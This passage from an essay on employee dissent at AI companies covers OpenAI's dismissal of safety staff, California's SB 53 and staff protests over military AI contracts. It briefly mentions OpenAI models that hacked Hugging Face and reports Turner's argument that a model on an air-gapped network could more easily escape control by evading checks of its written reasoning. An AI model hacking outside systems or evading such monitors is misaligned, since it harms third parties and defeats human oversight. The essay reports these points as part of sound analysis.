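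When a company loses such people, it also loses their knowledge of which tests their colleagues skipped and which promises their managers have forgotten. A replacement may need a year to learn what to object to. Other employees may also have been waiting for them to speak. In the Palermo experiment, two objectors in the room led most students to refuse, and a colleague who has resigned can no longer influence others in this way.

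Departures can also cancel out the effect of a screen. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and replaces everyone who leaves. As in the earlier example, 15 percent of its hires would dissent when the occasion arose if it used a weak screen, compared with 10 percent if it used none. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 30 percent of the dissenters and 10 percent of everyone else leave each year.

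1. The company starts with 150 dissenters and 850 others.
2. In the first year, 45 dissenters and 85 others leave.
3. The company hires 130 people to replace them, of whom 15 percent, or about 20, are dissenters.
4. It ends the year with about 125 dissenters, and the number keeps falling until hiring balances departures.

| Share of staff who would dissent | At the start | After one year | After three years | Eventually |
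|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the weak screen | 15% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Without a screen | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

After three years, the company that screens has fewer dissenters than the other company had at the start, though still more than it would have had without screening. A manager who wanted more dissent could gain more by persuading objectors to stay than by improving the interview. If dissenters left at the same 10 percent rate as everyone else, their share would remain at 15 percent.

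Nobody has published figures on whether objectors at AI companies leave faster than their colleagues, though the departures from OpenAI's safety teams suggest they do. In whistleblowing research, however, longer-serving employees were more likely to report wrongdoing, which would be surprising if most people inclined to object had left early.

A departure that hurts a company doesn't necessarily hurt the public. Leike went to Anthropic and continued the same kind of research. Kokotajlo became one of the best-known critics of the industry, which he could hardly have done from inside it, and Benton left Anthropic to help hold AI companies to account. People like them can influence laws and public opinion, but they can no longer refuse to run a training job at the company they left or tell a manager there that the tests aren't finished.

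### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Employers can also dismiss staff. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of how its models came to hack Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" adopted.

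OpenAI has said that all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose what any of them had done (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It stated publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

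Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in posts on X and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

| Researcher | Reason that OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
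| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior colleagues supported the work |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

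They also denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The article concerned whether people could still monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree on limits to designs that make such monitoring harder, and the three wrote that the leak had undermined that effort.

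The two sides still dispute the grounds for the dismissals, and outsiders can't settle the matter. OpenAI has published no evidence, although an employer can have good legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. Korbak says he received no reasons in writing. The three want to protect their reputations, but they also have a reason not to invent details that OpenAI could easily check against its own records, such as Wang's request to remove her access.

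Even if their account is entirely accurate, they may not have been dissenting, because they describe work that their managers knew about and parts of the leadership supported. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. But Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

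OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information, and that managers had already been annoyed with him for sending board members a memo about weak security. Two disputes don't prove a pattern of retaliation, but they show how exposed safety researchers are, because their work often requires them to talk to outsiders about things the company wants to keep secret. If the rules are vague, a manager who wants to get rid of a safety researcher can usually find a violation. A researcher who has been careless with secrets can also claim that the company is punishing her for her views.

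Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct was normal last month and grounds for dismissal this month, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". When Google dismissed employees for a sit-in in 2024, the remaining staff could at least see which act had led to the dismissals. At OpenAI, a cautious researcher who doesn't know what her dismissed colleagues did wrong may avoid everything they did, including talking to METR.

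This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from people OpenAI dismissed. Silence among staff can't confirm it, because staff with no complaints are silent too. Surveys of other workplaces have also produced conflicting results on whether fear of retaliation stops people from reporting. At OpenAI, the few staff who test models and deal with outside evaluators are the most likely to feel that fear, and also the most likely to find something worth reporting.

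The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect the company's secrets and its researchers, and would make future dismissals easier for others to judge.

### What the law protects

Until recently, an American employee who reported a dangerous but legal AI model had little protection, since whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. California changed this with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger.

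The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee is protected if she reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not if she goes to a journalist.

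The engineer who knows about the half-tested model would therefore have a stronger case if testing were part of her job. Even then, incomplete testing might not amount to a specific and substantial danger. Her case would be better if the company had promised those tests in the safety plan that the law requires large developers to publish, because breaking that promise could itself be a violation. This part of the law would probably not protect someone like Coxon, who trained models and feared where the whole race was heading.

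SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts to prevent these reports. It requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

Anthropic's staff gained some further protection when the company went public. Under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies may not punish employees who report that the company is deceiving its shareholders. The act would cover an employee who reported that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety testing, but not one who thought that an honestly described risk was too high. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee whose report to the financial regulator leads to a large fine also receives 10 to 30 percent of it. For the engineer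 with $10 million in shares, that reward could exceed the $500,000 she stood to lose.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover reports of AI dangers even where nobody had broken a law, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection from retaliation since August 2026. They may also go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

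None of the American laws clearly protects a researcher for talking to METR, which is a private nonprofit and not a government agency. If Korbak, Wang or Balesni had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 might cover that warning. The researchers would first have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

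## Employee protests over military contracts and what they changed

Whistleblower laws do little for an employee whose company signs a lawful contract that she thinks is immoral. Many technology workers have protested against such contracts anyway, especially contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Most of them worked at Google or Microsoft, which did not hire people for their concern about AI safety, so their protests help to show whether dissent requires values screening. The protests are also the best evidence on the fifth premise, that employee dissent will change the company's decisions.

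### Project Maven

In 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone footage. Staff learned of it early the next year and petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly 5 percent signed and at least one in 7,000 or so resigned.

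Managers defended the contract at first. In June 2018 they announced that Google would not renew it, and it lapsed the following March. Pichai also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. Employees have not won as much in any later protest against a military contract.

Nine engineers in Google's cloud division also put pressure on the company by refusing to build an "air gap", which cuts computers off from outside networks. Google needed it to win classified work, and managers postponed the project. By 2026, however, Google was supplying AI for air-gapped military networks, so the refusal only delayed the work.

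The protest ended Google's work on Maven but did not keep AI out of drone warfare. The Pentagon continued the project, and other contractors, including Palantir, took over Google's part. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted until February 2025, when the company removed it from its principles.

### What Google hired for

Google had not chosen the Maven protesters for their views on weapons or AI safety. Laszlo Bock, who ran its personnel department until 2016, wrote in *Work Rules!* (2015) that interviewers rated candidates on general cognitive ability, leadership, knowledge relevant to the job, and "Googleyness". He said Googleyness included intellectual humility, conscientiousness, comfort with ambiguity, and having taken some courageous or interesting paths in life. Courage might make an employee more likely to object, but it was a small part of one of the four scores, and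 a candidate who wanted to build drones could have done well on all four.

Some Google employees may instead have selected themselves because of the company's reputation. Its motto was "Don't be evil", which gave people who took that seriously a reason to apply. The Maven petitioners quoted the motto to Pichai, along with a line from the company's stated values about never jeopardising users' trust. They also warned him that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent.

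Later protesters appealed to the company's values too. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that one Google DeepMind employee hoped a union would help the company's leaders "grow a spine" and stand up for the principles they had preached for two decades. When a company has published a promise, employees can object by showing that it is breaking its word, without first having to win an argument about ethics. Google took this option away from future protesters when it deleted its pledge on weapons.

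The Project Maven protests at Google show that a company can get substantial dissent without screening for values in Anthropic's sense. Screening might still increase dissent, since about 95 percent of Google's staff did not sign the protest letter.

### Israeli contracts at Google and Microsoft

In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. That autumn, more than 90 Google employees signed an anonymous open letter asking the companies to withdraw. Protests grew during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud division, and police arrested nine of them.

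Google dismissed about 50 people over the protests, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Organisers said some of those dismissed had only been watching, while Google said all of them had been involved in the disruption. Google kept the contract, and Pichai told staff that the workplace was not somewhere to debate politics.

Microsoft's staff had more success, though it is unclear how much their protests contributed to it. A group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. More than 1,000 employees, about half a percent of the workforce, signed its petition. Members held a vigil, interrupted executives' speeches and occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired at least eight of them between October 2024 and August 2025.

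In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Three months later, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a new review and, in September, disabled some of the services the unit used, but continued its other work for the Israeli military.

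Smith credited the Guardian's reporting for the decision, and the timing supports him, because more than a year of petitions and disruption had not led to it. But the reporters had relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources, some of them at the company. Employees who gave reporters information may have achieved more than colleagues who were fired for demanding change in public. The protesters could still have helped by getting reporters interested in the company's contracts.

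### "We Will Not Be Divided" and OpenAI's agreement

In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop two restrictions from its contract, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use", which Platformer pointed out would allow nearly anything because almost no federal law governs military AI.

The day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. The letter is a sensible answer to the argument that a careful company must keep competing because its rivals will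 continue anyway. If staff at several companies show that they want the same limit, their leaders have less reason to expect a rival to break it.

More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed by the first evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Eventually around 100 people signed at OpenAI, or about 2 percent of its staff, and 800 to 1,000 at Google, or about half a percent. The comparison is unfair to Google, where most employees have nothing to do with AI. Signers could withhold their names, and neither company is known to have punished anyone for signing.

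At first, the letter barely counted as dissent at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that the signers asked their leaders to "continue to refuse", and that Altman had told staff OpenAI's Pentagon contract would include the same safeguards as Anthropic's. Then, hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, OpenAI announced an agreement. The company said it had kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

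Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names nobody else who left over the agreement.

Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, later said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so the concession can't be credited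 to staff alone. Kalinowski's complaint was mainly about haste, which a company can fix more easily than it can abandon a contract.

### Google's classified-use deal

Google took two months longer to agree terms with the Pentagon, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent that time trying to prevent a deal. He later gave a detailed account of the campaign that shows how objections travelled through the company.

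In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) reasoned that Google would hardly notice losing 100 ordinary research engineers but would be badly hurt by losing a few stars. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini models, who had publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act. Turner found many of them by noting who had reacted with a heart to his messages in an internal discussion channel.

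Dean did take one public step, joining more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in signing a court brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. But Turner wanted him to tell Pichai that he would resign if Google signed, and saw no evidence that he had.

Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, and sent them to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who did not reply. When Turner pressed them, they sent him to subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him to expect an answer in months. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never accept such a deal. Nobody threatened him, but the internal process produced no decision, even though he had pursued it about as far as an employee can.

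On 27 April, about 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, because Google would be unable to see how the military used its models. More than 20 of the signers were directors or vice presidents. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. That night, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had already signed.

The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who examined the terms said Google could not enforce these limits. Managers told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, half a percent of the workforce, and Google did not reverse its decision.

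At least four people resigned. Turner left without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*). In October, two more DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, left over military work. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

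Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids, and it had been her "dream company", she told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The day after Google's deal became public, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. Her contract barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life, but she spoke to reporters. She said that colleagues felt watched and feared for their careers, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

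DeepMind's London staff have also tried to unionise. They want Google to restore its pledge on weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. In May, 98 percent of those who voted supported unionising, but only staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union had voted. Talks with management failed, and on 12 November two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

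The table compares the protests. The shares are rough, because each divides the number of signers by the whole workforce.

| Protest | Staff who took part | Known cost to them | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers (5%) | At least 12 gave up their jobs | Let the contract lapse; ruled out weapons work until 2025 |
| Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | More than 90 signers in 2021 (under 0.1%); later sit-ins | About 50 dismissals | Kept the contract |
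| Microsoft, 2024–25 | More than 1,000 signers (0.5%) | At least eight dismissals | Disabled some services for one Israeli unit |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | 800–1,000 at Google (0.5%), about 100 at OpenAI (2%) | None known | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| OpenAI's agreement, 2026 | Unknown, apart from Kalinowski | One senior employee gave up her job | Promised to renegotiate parts |
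| Google's classified deal, 2026 | About 600 signers, later 1,000 (0.5%) | At least four gave up their jobs | Kept the deal |

Far more people will sign a letter than will risk their jobs. At Google in 2018, more than 300 employees signed for every one known to have resigned.

The fall from 5 percent to half a percent at Google overstates how far opposition shrank. The workforce had more than doubled, the Maven petition circulated for longer, and many employees in 2026 did not know about the letter. Some may also have come to think that democracies need advanced weapons, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody has published a survey that would separate these explanations.

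### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which screens for values more openly than the other companies, was the only one to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Its leaders made that decision, and employees who agreed with it were not dissenting, so the refusal is not evidence that screening produces dissent.

The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by cancelling its contracts and labelling it a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. Anthropic sued. Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to staff that, late in the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept the existing terms if Anthropic deleted a single phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". That phrase ruled out the use that worried the company most, which was profiling Americans with AI from data the government had bought.

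The memo shows that Amodei kept his staff informed, but not that they had pressed him to refuse. No petition or threat of resignation inside Anthropic has come to light. Perhaps none was needed because he already held the view his employees would have urged on him. He may also have expected many of them to leave if he gave in, but outsiders can't tell from the refusal whether that influenced him.

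Anthropic's staff had an earlier chance to object to military work. Lovely notes that the Pentagon had been using Claude in classified settings through Project Maven, the programme that Google's staff had protested against. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's employees held no comparable protest. They may have trusted the two restrictions or, like Amodei, thought that some military uses of AI are justified.

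In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a DeepMind employee gave a harsher explanation, calling Anthropic's staff "Dario-pilled", meaning blindly devoted to their founder and mission. This is a rival's opinion, and the same person said that some people at Anthropic were warming to organising, partly because they were concerned about who controls the company. If Amodei had accepted the Pentagon's terms, that would have been a real test of the screening.

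### Why employees lost leverage

Money explains part of the difference between 2018 and 2026. Suppose each engineer who leaves costs Google $1 million in recruitment and lost work. Twelve resignations would then cost $12 million, more than the Maven contract, which The Next Web values at a few million dollars. For a $1 billion contract, 1,000 engineers would have to leave to cause an equal loss. The real comparison in 2018 was less favourable to the protesters, because leaked emails suggested that Google's executives expected Maven to lead to much bigger contracts.

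Refusing the Pentagon has also become riskier for employers. In 2018, Google could do so and lose only the business. By 2026, its executives had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

Google could also point to competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted similar terms. This weakens a protest because employees can't argue that their company is doing something unusually bad, and those who want to resign have fewer places to go with a clear conscience. The Maven petitioners had anticipated the comparison with competitors, writing that other companies' involvement did not make the work any less risky for Google.

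Employees blame several other changes. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven (not the reporter of the same surname), said that layoffs across the industry had made it harder to organise. Employees who have seen colleagues laid off through no fault of their own will think harder before giving a manager a reason to fire them. Nolan also said that Google had learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2018 petitioners had used such channels to find one another.

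Secrecy slowed the protest further. A DeepMind researcher said that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating with the Pentagon, or that it had signed a contract. Employees who learn of a contract only after it is signed have to persuade the company to break it. Managers' assurances that Google would not sign may have had a similar effect, since employees who believed them had no reason to risk their credibility by protesting.

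The same researcher said automation was making it harder to mount the kind of pushback that ended Maven, because companies need fewer people. Lovely adds that AI researchers are very hard to replace for now, but they are building systems meant to do their jobs, so they will lose their leverage if they succeed. He urges them to use that leverage soon.

Nearly all these explanations come from employees and their supporters. A simpler one is that Google's leaders changed their minds. Hassabis said in 2025 that he could no longer take for granted that democratic values would win, and that Google therefore had to work with governments. Leaders will put up with more protest over a contract they regard as a duty than over one they see as a small piece of business.

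Employees who are hard to replace have kept some leverage. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is so worried about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. After Liguori published her contract, the company began revising the lifelong ban on criticism. The organisers have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that could greatly improve Gemini but continue with minor updates so that managers would not notice. This is very close to what Landier and colleagues called passive resistance, and it suits research because a manager can't easily tell whether someone has run out of ideas or stopped trying.

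A union would make refusal safer by spreading the risk among staff, but it might not win the right to negotiate over military contracts. According to the organisers, DeepMind's lawyers argue that employees may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

Turner wrote that a threat by ten senior people can fall apart if the company offers a few of them a $15 million bonus to stay, because the others will no longer know who is still committed. He hoped to avoid this by relying on one person, so his strategy depended entirely on whether that person would act.

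### Do leaders hold back for fear of losing staff?

Supporters of values screening could say that public protests are a poor measure of whether it works. If leaders know that their best people would leave over an unsafe decision, they may never propose it, and nobody will need to object. On this view, screening works best at companies where outsiders see no dissent.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made Google promise that no military would use their technology. They had turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept independent ethical oversight. Google agreed to the military condition before any employee protest, because it wanted DeepMind's people.

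In October 2018, a few months after the Maven protest, Google also withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won anyway. By December 2022, Google had accepted a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced it, so if fear of another revolt restrained the company, the restraint lasted about four years.

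The clearest recent effect of the protests was on how some Pentagon officials saw Google. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that they were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven after staff protests eight years earlier, and that the brief supporting Anthropic had revived their doubts. Turner, who had recruited Dean and several other signers, quotes the report as evidence that his campaign had some effect. The Pentagon went ahead with Google despite these doubts.

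Leaders who fear their employees' reaction don't have to change their plans. They can raise pay, as Google did for DeepMind's founders and staff in 2017, when the founders tried to break away from the company. They can also keep the decision quiet. If Google's managers kept the Pentagon talks from staff because they expected an outcry, the prospect of dissent made them more secretive but didn't change their decision.

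The claim is hard to test, because a decision that leaders never propose leaves no record. Better evidence would be board minutes or messages in which executives reject a plan because of how staff would respond. Anthropic's refusal fits the claim, but its leaders may have refused simply because they meant what they said. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop the pledge on guaranteed safeguards counts somewhat against the claim. A workforce screened for concern about safety did not deter the leaders from that change, either because they expected staff to accept their reasons or because they feared falling behind more than resignations.

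Fear that employees will quit probably restrains leaders when those employees are hard to replace and are sure to find out what the leaders do. It will restrain them less if the company has hired people who trust its leaders' judgment, because those people are easier to reassure.

### From military contracts to unsafe models

An employee can form an opinion about a military contract from a news report. She doesn't need to understand how a model works to think that a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill, and thousands of colleagues can reach the same view from the same report. But if an engineer's managers plan to release a half-tested model, perhaps 30 people would know, and only some of them could judge how much the missing tests matter.

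With so few people, a mass protest is almost impossible. If those 30 people signed a petition at the Maven rate of 5 percent, one or two would sign. At the 2026 rate of half a percent, probably none would. People who work on testing should care more than the average employee, so the share who sign could be much higher, but even a petition from five testers would be far smaller than one from 4,000 employees.

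Those five would have other advantages. Managers may need their signatures to show that the model is safe, much as Google needed its nine engineers to build the air gap. The five would also know facts that nobody else knows, and the Microsoft case suggests that facts can achieve more than a large number of protesters. However, a company can easily identify a handful of people, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff shows how quickly such people can lose their access.

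Employees would also have less time to protest a skipped test. Google's staff had about two months between the first reports of its talks and the signing, while a decision to skip a test might take an afternoon. They would probably have less influence too, because a model release is an AI company's main business. Lovely expects AI workers to have a lot of influence over Pentagon contracts but not enough to turn their employers away from building ever more capable AI, which those employers want most. Google would not give up one customer over 1,000 signatures, so it is unlikely to delay its flagship product over a few.

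The two kinds of dissent may also attract different people. Biddle contrasts Liguori, who left over what Google was already doing, with researchers who quit over what AI might do in the future. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the field worry more about human extinction than about military contracts. If so, a company could successfully screen for people who fear an AI catastrophe and still hire few who would object to a weapons deal, or the reverse.

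But some people object to both. Turner worked on AI safety, and Kirsch said that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military AI and for developing superintelligence. Turner also made a technical safety argument against the Pentagon deal. On an isolated military network, he wrote, nobody with the right training would be checking the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, so a model trying to escape human control could do so more easily. He put this argument in an appendix. The letter to Pichai relied on the simpler point that Google would not know what its models were doing.

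The military protests are good evidence that employees who were never screened for their values will oppose their employer, at least when the wrong seems plain and colleagues object too. They are much weaker evidence that employees would object to a technical danger that only a few people understand. Screening may matter more there, because so few people are in a position to object that the values of each one matter a great deal. A company that took this seriously would worry less about the values of its whole workforce and more about whom it puts in charge of testing.
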